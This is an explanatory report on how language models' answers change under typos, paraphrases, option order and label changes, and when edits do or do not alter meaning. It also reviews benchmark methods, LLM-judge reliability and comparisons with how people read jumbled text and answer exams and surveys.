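# Semantic and Syntactic Brittleness in Language Models: How Typos, Noise and Label Order Affect Models and People

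## What it means for a model to be brittle

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, working from the exact string of characters it receives. Two strings that any reader would take for the same question are therefore different inputs, and they sometimes lead to different answers. A model is brittle when its answer changes with the form of the text alone, or stays the same when a change in meaning should alter it. For example, a misspelled word can change the answer, or an added "not" can leave it unchanged.

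A tiny change in form can be enough to change a model's answers. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study of moral dilemmas in which GPT models seemed to value saving more lives and to put humans before animals. Two other researchers, Oh and Demberg, then renamed the choices from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. The dilemmas had not changed, so the original result depended at least partly on the labels.

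### From text to tokens to an answer

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token, while a misspelling of it can break into several. As Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, nearly identical strings can therefore become different token sequences.

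From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If candidate *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a lower temperature favors the leader. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next one. At temperature 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the program simply takes the candidate with the highest score.

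### Why one prompt can give two answers

The random draw is the obvious reason why the same prompt, the text a user submits, can give different answers on two runs. To measure how often this happens, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question of MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, ten times. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten replies chose the same option. For deepseek-llm-7b, a small model, the share of consistently answered questions fell from 74% at temperature 0.3 to 34% at temperature 1, while average accuracy fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%. Three larger models answered between 87% and 99% of questions consistently, depending on the model and the temperature.

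Models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where nothing is left to chance. Horace He (2025), in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with traffic and changes the order of the arithmetic, so the output one user gets depends slightly on how busy the server is.

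Such differences are small and matter mainly when the model is nearly undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran the same prompts alongside different sets of other prompts and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, far more than those close to 0 or 1. So a model that gives one option 51% and another 49% may well switch its answer on a second run, while a model at 99% almost certainly will not.

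Models can give different outputs when the same prompt is repeated, which complicates any test for brittleness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. With altered prompts, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. These figures count any difference in the text, including harmless changes of wording. Altering the prompt did have an effect, but some of the variation would have occurred anyway, so a single changed answer after a single typo is weak evidence of brittleness. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used one run per prompt in *Brittlebench*, a large test of models under altered prompts, so they treat their estimate of the variation due to the prompt as an upper bound.

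### What a multiple-choice prompt looks like

Much of the evidence on brittleness comes from multiple-choice tests. A minimal prompt looks like this:

> Answer with the letter of the correct option.
>
> Which of these two animals is a mammal?
>
> A. Whale
>
> B. Shark
>
> Answer:

Real tests usually offer four or five options. A short program reads the letter of the chosen option from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. Pinhanez and colleagues, for instance, told the model to begin its reply with the letter and in most runs cut the reply off after three tokens.

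The lettered format is attractive because nobody has to decide whether "a whale" and "the whale, which breathes air" are the same answer. With free-form replies, researchers often leave that decision to a second language model, an LLM judge, which can make mistakes. But in the lettered format, the whole answer depends on one token. The option label (the letter or number attached to an option) and the option position (its place in the list) can both influence that token, though neither has anything to do with animals.

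### The two faults

A meaning-preserving change keeps the same answer right and removes nothing needed to find it. Romanou and colleagues use essentially this criterion. A meaning-altering change makes a different answer right. Some edits do neither and are not useful for either test. For example, deleting the word "mammal" from the question above leaves it with no right answer.

Suppose a model correctly answers A to the question about the whale and the shark. Someone then misspells a word in the question or adds a "not". After either edit, the model may keep its answer or change it, which gives four cases.

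| | The answer stays A | The answer changes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning:** "Which of these two animals is a mamal?" | Correct. The typo made no difference. | **Syntactic brittleness.** The whale is still the mammal. |
| **Changed meaning:** "Which of these two animals is not a mammal?" | **Semantic brittleness.** The right answer is now the shark. | Correct. The answer followed the "not". |

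With more answer options, a model can also show the semantic fault by changing its answer to a wrong one. For example, if the question asks for the smallest planet instead of the largest, a model that changes its answer from Jupiter to Mars is wrong, because the smallest planet is Mercury.

The table holds only if the model answered the original question correctly. A model that wrongly answered B to the original question would be right by luck if it still answered B after "not" was added. It therefore makes sense to look separately at the questions a model got right in their original form.

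Both rows are necessary. A model that replied A to every prompt would pass any number of typo tests without understanding any of them. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, give a less extreme example. They compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version from which they had removed about a third of the parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). When they asked for the largest planet in various wordings, the full model gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers, and its most common answer made up only 20% of the total. The reduced model answered "the sun" six times out of ten, which made it more stable than the full model, but that answer was wrong.

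Average accuracy can hide the first fault because flips in opposite directions cancel out. A flip is a change in the answer, or in its correctness, between two variants of one question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from several tests, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and ran 13 models without random sampling. Each reply was judged correct, incorrect or not attempted. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of the original questions correctly. When each question was scored by the majority verdict across all its wordings, accuracy barely changed, to 52.7%. Yet the majority verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording for 16.5% of the questions, and the model's replies received at least two different verdicts for 30.8%.

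### What different authors call them

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary, and the same word can refer to opposite cells of the table. Flouro and Chadwick use "semantic stability" for a model's agreement with itself across rewordings that keep the meaning, so a failure of semantic stability in their sense belongs in the top row. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) calls much the same failure "surface-form brittleness."

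"Syntactic" causes the opposite problem, because many authors use it only for grammar. Kostić and colleagues distinguish syntactic changes, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, from lexical changes, which replace words with synonyms. In *perturber* (2026), a software service for generating variants, "syntactic paraphrasing" likewise means changing the sentence structure but keeping the wording. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test from which MMLU-Redux derives, Kostić and colleagues found that syntactic changes lowered the scores of 23 models by an average of 1.64 percentage points, and lexical changes by 7.72. A reader who took "syntactic" to cover every change of form would therefore think the models much less brittle than they are.

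In this report, "syntactic" broadly covers spelling, spacing, labels and the order of options as well as grammar, and "surface brittleness" means the same as "syntactic brittleness". "Semantic brittleness" means only the failure to follow a change of meaning. The distinction depends on whether the right answer has changed, regardless of the kind of edit, so a synonym that leaves the right answer unchanged tests for syntactic brittleness. The closest match among existing frameworks is probably *FLUKE* (2025), which separates tests of spelling from "semantics" tests that alter the meaning to various degrees, including tests of negation.

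### Early findings

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) did the most to draw attention to typos. Belinkov and Bisk took systems trained on clean text and gave them noisy French, German and Czech to translate into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The Nematus system scored 34.2 on clean German. Its score fell to 3.4 when they swapped two neighboring inner letters in every word of at least four letters, and to 10.7 when they inserted real mistakes, collected from Wikipedia revisions and language learners, into about 40% of the words. Both tests used much more noise than an ordinary message contains. Still, a German speaker had no trouble translating a heavily scrambled sentence that the systems turned into nonsense.

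*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) named both faults. An overly sensitive model treats two inputs with the same meaning as different, and an overly stable one treats two inputs with different meanings as the same. Jia and Liang tested for the second fault. They gave systems a paragraph and a question about it, and added a sentence to the paragraph that shared many words with the question but did not answer it. One system's score fell from 80.0 to 46.9, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2. This example fits the table awkwardly. The right answer stays the same, so a changed answer is a syntactic fault by the definitions above, but the cause is that the system confused two sentences with different meanings.

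Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, used "Should-Not-Change" tests to measure over-sensitivity and "Should-Change" tests to measure over-stability. One "Should-Change" test negated the main verb of a user's message. A technical support system's replies still matched the reference reply to the original message about as well as before (6.06 against 5.94 on one measure), although a good system's replies should have matched it less.

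*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, the method and software tool that later work most often builds on. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that should not affect the output, and its directional expectation tests change it in ways that should move the output in a known direction. The paper applied both to software that rates text as positive or negative. One invariance test swaps two neighboring characters, and the five systems tested failed it in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases. One directional test adds a negative phrase, such as "You are lame.", to a tweet about an airline, which should not make the rating more positive. Google's commercial service gave a more positive rating in 34.6% of these cases.

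All these results come from earlier systems, most trained for a single job such as translating or rating sentiment, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of today's general-purpose models. But the faults persist in newer models. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered the MMLU score of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model, by roughly 2%.

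## Deciding whether a change alters the meaning

The size of an edit does not show whether it changes the meaning. One wrong letter can reverse a question, while a complete rewrite can leave it intact. Four checks cover most cases:

1. Does the right answer stay the same? If it changes, the variant belongs in a test for semantic brittleness.
2. Does the variant still contain everything a reader needs to find the answer? A word problem that has lost one of its numbers fails here.
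3. Does each version entail the other? One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For questions, this means that a complete answer to either version also answers the other. "Which planet is the largest?" and "Which planet has the Great Red Spot?" both lead to Jupiter, but they are different questions, and a person may know the answer to only one.
4. Would a reader notice a different intention? "Why did she resign?" and "Why on earth did she resign?" ask for the same facts, but the longer version also expresses disbelief.

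Romanou and colleagues' criterion covers only whether the right answer changes and whether information is lost. It is easy to apply but allows additions, and some of their variants give the model a persona or add an emotional phrase. The stricter checklist in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) rules out irrelevant additions, requires technical terms to stay equivalent, and treats a request for percentages as different from a request for ratios.

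The looser criterion is enough for typos and spacing changes, because these edits rarely turn one question into another with the same answer. Rewordings also need the entailment check, because a paraphrase can replace a hard question with an easier one without anyone noticing.

### How two studies checked their variants

Romanou and colleagues examined the four kinds of change that seemed most likely to damage a question: typos, merged words, split words, and the deletion of stop words (small words such as "of" and "the"). They applied each to six multiple-choice tests. For every combination of test and change, GPT-5 compared 100 variants with their originals to check whether crucial information had changed or gone missing. It flagged 5 of the 2,400 pairs and passed the other 99.8%. Three experts labeled 35 pairs per combination in the same way. They agreed with each other in 89.2% of cases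 and with GPT-5 in 94.0%.

The experts were evidently stricter than GPT-5. When people disagree about whether a variant is damaged, at least one of them must think it is, so three experts who each flagged only 0.2% of the pairs could not have disagreed about one pair in ten. They must have flagged at least 3.6%. GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, and the experts differed from it in 6% of cases, which suggests a figure nearer 6%. Some of those flags may have been mistakes, so the true rate of damage could lie anywhere between 0.2% and about 6%. Damaged questions could therefore explain part of the small loss that typos caused Claude Opus 4.5 on MMLU.

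Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword whole questions, which leaves more room for the meaning to change. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original and put the rest through two filters. First, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether both versions had the same intent and assumptions and were interchangeable. Then a smaller model, trained to recognize entailment, had to give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. A one-way filter could accept a paraphrase that drops a detail, since "Anna bought a red car" entails "Anna bought a car".

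Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing." Their judgments matched the filters' results for 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school-level word problems). Agreement was lowest for word problems, probably because each contains several quantities and relations, and a paraphrase can blur any of them.

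### Hard cases

Small slips are often harder to classify than rewordings. The examples below show how much depends on the rest of the sentence.

| Original | Variant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which form do new employees sign? | Which from do new employees sign? | Same meaning. "From" makes no sense here. |
| Which of these drugs do doctors now give to children? | Which of these drugs do doctors not give to children? | Changed meaning. Both versions make sense. |
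| What does metoprolol treat? | What does metoprlol treat? | Same meaning. Only one drug fits. |
| A patient takes 50 mg twice a day. What is the daily dose? | A patient takes 500 mg twice a day. What is the daily dose? | Changed meaning. The dose is now 1,000 mg, not 100 mg. |
| What is the capital of France? | What capital France? | Same meaning. No other question is plausible. |
| A $50 ticket goes up to $60. What does it cost now? | A $50 ticket goes up $60. What does it cost now? | Changed meaning. The price is now $110, not $60. |

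A typo keeps the meaning if the text still has only one sensible reading, and that reading is the original one. If a typo changes "now" to "not" in a question and the question still makes sense, nobody who sees only the changed version could know that the writer meant "now". A model that answers the question as written is right. Such variants don't belong in a typo test, but with a corrected answer key they make good tests of semantic brittleness.

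Some typos leave a word with no sensible reading, or with more than one. For example, "hydraxyzine" could mean hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, or hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. A variant like that fails the check for lost information, and the tester should drop it.

Errors in medical records suggest which words to protect. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of dictation software in clinics, reports that numbers and short common words are frequent sources of error, and that at least one system almost never got the drug name metoprolol succinate right. In radiology, confusing left and right is among the most common mistakes. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) counts as factual errors a wrong side, centimeters in place of millimeters, and punctuation that makes a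 sentence ambiguous. People typing questions make different mistakes from dictation software, but the facts depend on the same words. A program that adds random typos should therefore skip numbers, units, names, negations and words such as "left".

Romanou and colleagues shielded mathematical expressions from typos, but an edit still caused damage when it split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted an "of" or "to" that linked two quantities. Deleting stop words needs particular care because some widely used stop-word lists include "not".

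Replacing a technical term with a synonym can change a question's meaning. Kostić and colleagues require a variant to be true under exactly the same conditions as the original, and they told the model that wrote their synonyms to keep specialist terminology. Yet in one of their examples, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The two phrases mean much the same in everyday language, but only "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory. In a psychology test, this changes the meaning, because a student who knows the theory by name no longer has the name to recognize it by. Kostić and colleagues don't report having people check the variants, so some of the 7.72-point drop they found for lexical changes may come from questions whose meaning changed.

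Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question usually keeps the meaning, except when an option refers to other options. "All of the above" at the top of a list refers to nothing, and "both a) and b)" refers to the wrong options once they have moved. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, contained 18 such questions and handled them correctly. It left the order alone where an option mentioned other letters. Where the last option was "all of the above" or "none of the above", it kept that option last and shuffled the rest. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) treated every reordering of MMLU as equivalent and mentioned no such exception.

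More than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Research on test design recommends this because a random order may make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. Shuffling the numbers may therefore make a question harder, even though it preserves the meaning.

Reversing a rating scale changes which number goes with each answer but keeps the meaning. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) uses the question "How important is religion in your life?" In one version, 1 stands for "very important" and 4 for "not at all important"; the other version swaps these labels. A model that replies 1 both times has switched from one extreme to the other, while a consistent model that replies 1 to the first version replies 4 to the second. Replies must therefore be compared by their descriptions, not their numbers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) converted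 replies to a common scale from 0 to 1 before comparing them, and still found that reversing the scale shifted a small model's average answers by about 0.20. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares survey answers from people and models, likewise kept the numbers and reversed their labels.

### Spelling as information about the writer

"c u tonite" and "see you tonight" convey the same facts but give readers different impressions of the writer. Linguists call the facts the referential meaning and the impression the social meaning. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) measured social meaning with 70 pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word. They asked 217 people born in Britain and 12 language models to rate each tweet's formality and its writer's carefulness from 0 to 100, and to guess the writer's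 age.

People rated the standard spellings 66 for formality on average and the unconventional ones 22. Carefulness fell from 75 to 33, and the guessed age from 33 to 22. Numbers in place of letters, as in "2morrow", lowered formality by 56 points and carefulness by 34. Swapped letters, which look accidental, lowered formality by only 30 points but carefulness by 50. The participants knew the study was about spelling, and the relevant word was underlined, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary reading.

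GPT-5's ratings followed a broadly similar pattern, but it marked writers down more for typos. Swapped letters lowered its carefulness rating by 72 points. Misreading the words wasn't the cause, since most of the models got every standard spelling right when Nguyen and Rosseel asked for them.

A model may let spelling influence its tone, for instance by replying casually to a casual message, but the facts in the reply should stay the same. Someone who types "can i take ibuprofin w my bp meds" needs the same warning as someone who writes in full sentences. If the model drops the warning for the first person, that is syntactic brittleness. Faghih and colleagues drew a similar line when they made their paraphrases. Some were casual or formal in tone, but the instructions forbade any change of meaning or sentiment.

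A typo that preserves the meaning in other tasks can alter it when the user asks about the writing itself. If a user pastes in an email and asks whether it really comes from a bank, the misspellings are evidence, and correcting them removes information needed for the answer. The same is true if the user asks how formal a message sounds.

### Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 in both roles. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write and judge the paraphrases, and also tested it as one of their 13 models.

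A blind spot shared by the judge and a tested model could distort the results in that model's favor in two ways. If the judge misses a real change of meaning, the variant stays in the test. The similar model also misses the change, keeps its answer and appears stable, while a better model correctly changes its answer and loses points. If the judge instead mistakes a harmless variant for a change of meaning and removes it, the test loses a question that the similar model might have answered wrongly.

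Language models do share many of their mistakes about entailment. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and had them decide whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

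Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same pairs. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. More judges of the same kind would not help much, since the result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

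Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so a panel would make fewer mistakes on plain paraphrases. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found much the same problem with another panel, whose ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate models shared even more of their errors, including models from different providers. A judge from another provider is still the better choice, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges tend to accept wrong answers that they share with the tested model, especially if both come from the same company.

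Faghih and colleagues tested how much their judge affected the results by keeping only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. On GSM8K, this raised agreement with people from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which the majority result across wordings differed from the original result barely changed for GPT-3.5, from 12.70% to 12.77%. It fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini. The weaker model's instability was therefore real, but doubtful paraphrases may have caused up to half of the apparent instability in the stronger ones. The stricter set also had slightly fewer wordings per question, which may explain some of the fall. GPT-4.1-mini's figure fell the most, even though it had approved all the paraphrases that GPT-5 removed. So a model can miss a difference when it compares two questions and still respond to it when it answers them, which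 weakens the objection.

People can measure a judge's error rate and correct its mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. The need for human checks varies greatly with the language. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) had native speakers of three languages check 300 machine-made paraphrases per language that had passed an automatic filter for similarity of meaning. The speakers accepted 96.0% in English, 90.7% in Russian and 70.7% in Serbian. Some paraphrases were rejected only because they sounded unnatural, and the typical correction changed one to three words.

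Having people check a small sample cannot rule out rare damage, however. If they check 35 variants and find nothing wrong, the true share of damaged variants could still be as high as 8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence); with 100 variants it could be 3%. People also cannot settle cases on which they disagree, as Karne's two Serbian validators often did. In both Brittlebench and the study by Faghih and colleagues, the checkers saw each variant next to its original. They already knew what a garbled word was supposed to be, so their approval does not prove that someone who saw only the variant would have understood it.

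## Finding out how people respond to the same changes

Typos and reordered options can affect people as well as models. If people who see only the changed version of a question make about as many extra mistakes as a model does, the change has probably made the question harder for any reader. To check this, a tester needs a human baseline, which measures how much people's answers change when the text is changed in the same way. Few studies of models measure this baseline, and some assume it is zero. That assumption is nearly right for the effect of a few swapped letters on comprehension, but it is wrong for opinion surveys, where the order of options does affect people's answers.

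### Jumbled letters

The belief that jumbled letters hardly matter comes in large part from a text that spread on the internet in September 2003. The text, whose own words had their middle letters jumbled, attributed to Cambridge University the finding that letter order is unimportant as long as the first and last letters stay in place. This supposed effect was later called "typoglycemia". Matt Davis, who worked on language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there. The idea seems to go back to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 thesis at the University of Nottingham, which found that randomizing the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding.

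Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how jumbled letters affect reading. Thirty students read 80 sentences while a device recorded their eye movements. The jumbled sentences had letters swapped in every content word (such as a noun or verb) with more than four letters. These made up about 40% of all words.

| Where the letters changed places | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
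|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students looked at more places in each jumbled sentence, stayed longer on each, and went back more often. The true effect is probably larger, since most of the words were intact. The jumbling mostly slowed the students down. They still answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half reported a few words they had not understood.

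Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, found the same pattern in 20 young adults and 20 people over 65. Both groups read jumbled sentences more slowly, and swaps at the beginning of words slowed the older group most. But comprehension averaged 94% and did not depend on whether the letters were in order. Afterwards the participants reread the sentences and circled every word they did not understand. Of the 40 people, 31 circled no jumbled words, and nobody circled more than two.

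This is good evidence that people can cope with swapped letters, but the comprehension questions may have been too easy to show a small loss of understanding. They had yes-or-no answers, so readers could score 50% by guessing. The readers also took as long as they liked over each sentence. In a timed exam, slower reading could lead to wrong or missing answers.

The internet story is wrong about reading time, and it also misleads because its sample text is unusually easy. Davis points out that 8 of the 15 words in one of its sentences are intact. The rule cannot change words of two or three letters, so most of the grammar survives. Many of the altered words only have neighboring letters swapped, none has turned into another word, and the text is predictable. A news sentence that followed the same rule contained the phrase "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", which most readers will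 struggle to recognize as "the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient".

Some jumbled sentences have more than one solution. Davis quotes "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, or that the shapers had points and pleats. Scrambling words automatically can produce such sentences by accident, and testers should drop them for the same reason they should drop "hydraxyzine".

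Replacing letters disrupts reading far more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues summarize a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced letters inside words ("pncblem" for "problem"). It tripled with dissimilar letters ("prkylem") and quadrupled when these came at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension suffered in every version except the one with similar-looking letters inside the word. The results also show that context alone is not enough to identify a word. Swapping keeps all the right letters in the word, but hitting the wrong key replaces one, so a human baseline for swaps is little help in predicting how people read such typos.

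### The order of options in exams

In multiple-choice exams, the position of the right answer changes how often people find it. To prevent cheating, the Universidad Nacional de Colombia prints several booklets of its entrance exam, with the same questions in the same order but each right answer placed at random under A, B, C or D. *Innocuous Exam Features?* (Franco and Povea, 2024) analyzed the answers of 95,873 applicants. Applicants were right about 44% of the time when the correct answer was A, slightly less often when it was B or C, and 2.3 percentage points less often when it was D than when it was A.

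The loss at D was 3.4 points for the weakest fifth of applicants and 1.4 points for the strongest. Franco and Povea suspect that many applicants stop at the first option that looks right, especially on hard questions or when time is short, and that guessing explains part of the rest. Applicants were 3% less likely to get into their preferred program if the share of Ds among the right answers in their mathematics booklet happened to be one standard deviation (6.7 percentage points) higher.

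Position matters far more when people have no other basis for choosing. *Guess where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) reports that on isolated questions, people prefer the middle positions to the outer ones by as much as 3 or 4 to 1. The preference is much weaker in real tests with four options, where about 55% of wrong answers fall on the two middle options, compared with the 50% expected from an even spread. People who write tests also tend to put the right answer in the middle.

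Both studies suggest that people do worse when the right answer is D, but they differ on A. A preference for the middle should make A unpopular too, yet in Colombia people did best when the right answer was A. Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017) modeled the difficulty of each position in another high-stakes exam and found only very slight differences. So a tester cannot assume that people always favor the same positions. The labels matter too, as Palmer and Sauer (2017) found in *Reducing Position Effects in Guessing from Multiple-Choice Questions*. People avoided the outer options less when dashes or shapes replaced the usual letters or numbers.

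For factual questions, a reasonable human baseline is a change of one to three points in accuracy. A model whose score moves by two points when the right answer moves from A to D does about as well as the applicants in Colombia. If the model answers most questions correctly, the strongest fifth of applicants is a fairer comparison, and a two-point change is slightly worse than theirs.

### Opinion surveys

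Opinion questions have no right answer, so their form can have more influence on how people respond. In written surveys, people tend to favor options near the top of the list. In interviews, where people hear the options, research has also found a preference for the last ones. Wording affects answers too, and people with firm opinions are less easily swayed. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used these findings to test whether models react to the same changes as people do.

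They took opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans and changed them in five ways known to affect people's answers.

| Change to the question | What people tend to do | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leading wording, such as "Wouldn't you agree that …?" | Agree more often | 176 |
| "Forbid" instead of "not allow" | Answer differently, although the two mean the same | 40 |
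| Reversed order of options | Favor the options now at the top | 271 |
| An added "don't know" | Move there from the middle option if they have no opinion | 126 |
| A middle option added or removed | Move between the middle and the mild options beside it | 126 |

They also made three versions of each original question, each with a different kind of typo, and assumed that the typos would not affect people. One kind occasionally replaced a letter in a word with a random one, another swapped two neighboring inner letters in each longer word, and the last scrambled all the inner letters. The 739 pairs in the table came from 613 original questions, because the last two changes of option used the same 126 questions. The typos added 1,839 pairs, for a total of 2,578.

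The nine models were Llama 2 in three sizes, the chat version of each, a variant called Solar, and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each model answered every version of every question 50 times at temperature 1. Tjuatja and colleagues compared how often each model chose the options that the change should affect, with and without the change. They averaged the difference over all questions and tested whether the average differed reliably from zero. A human-like model's answers would shift in the expected direction after each of the five changes but would not shift after the typos.

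None of the nine models matched people on all five changes, and all nine reacted to typos on at least some questions. The leading wording made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the first option 5.5 percentage points more often, a shift in the same direction as people's. But scrambling the inner letters of words in the original questions made it choose the first option 28.7 points less often. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest to people. According to the full results table, it reacted reliably to typos in only one of five groups of questions, though the paper's text reports three.

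The chat versions had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model toward replies that people rate highly. In 29 comparisons, a base model and its chat version both reacted reliably to typos, and the chat version reacted more strongly in 23 of them. On average, its reaction was 81% larger. But the chat versions were generally less responsive to the changes that sway people, except when a middle option was added or removed. Unlike people, seven of the nine models did not tend to shift their answers more when they were less certain about the original question.

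The study's weak point is its evidence about people, because Tjuatja and colleagues did not put the changed questions to any new participants. They took the direction of the human effects from earlier research and compared only directions, not sizes. For the typos, they relied on Rawlinson's work, which was about whether people could read jumbled text, not how they answered surveys. People slowed down by jumbled words might skim the options or choose the middle one. Replaced letters are a greater problem, since the 1975 experiment found that they can hurt comprehension. One published example turns "A woman will be elected" into "A woman wilp we elected", where "be" has become another real word.

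Some of the pairs also differ in more than their form. In one pair from the "forbid" group, the original question is about advertisers using facial recognition to see how people respond to displays, while the changed version is about companies using it to track employees' attendance. A person could sensibly accept one use and reject the other, so the results for that group are hard to interpret.

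All nine models are from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to current models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* partly confirmed the findings in 2026, when it found that reversing a rating scale still shifted a small model's answers. The finding about typos is more interesting and needs to be repeated with current models and real survey participants.

### Text that models read better than people

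Some changes affect people more than models. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters in every word, including the first and last, and asked models to restore the sentence. One sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", which was originally "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". The sentences came from news published between March and August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them.

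Cao and colleagues measured success by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of the damage that the model repaired:

$$\text{recovery rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from original to restored text}}{\text{distance from original to scrambled text}}$$

GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% whether or not the first and last letters stayed in place. The other models did fairly well when those two letters stayed fixed, as in the internet story, but much worse when every letter could move.

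In a second task, the models answered questions about a scrambled passage. A model may know or guess some answers without the passage, so Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy with a passage of random letters and used it as the floor:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy with each kind of passage. Suppose a model scores 40% with random letters, 90% with the clean passage and 84% with the scrambled one. The clean passage adds 50 points over random letters and the scrambled one adds 44, so the model keeps 88% of the gain. GPT-4 kept 87.8%. On mathematical word problems with every word scrambled but the numbers unchanged, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

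Cao and colleagues remark that people often find such text hard to read, but they did not test this. Anyone who tries the golf sentence will probably agree with them. But restoring scrambled words is partly a matter of solving anagrams, and Davis mentions a simple program that was much better at it than people long before language models existed. GPT-4's success, though impressive, therefore does not show that it reads better than people in general.

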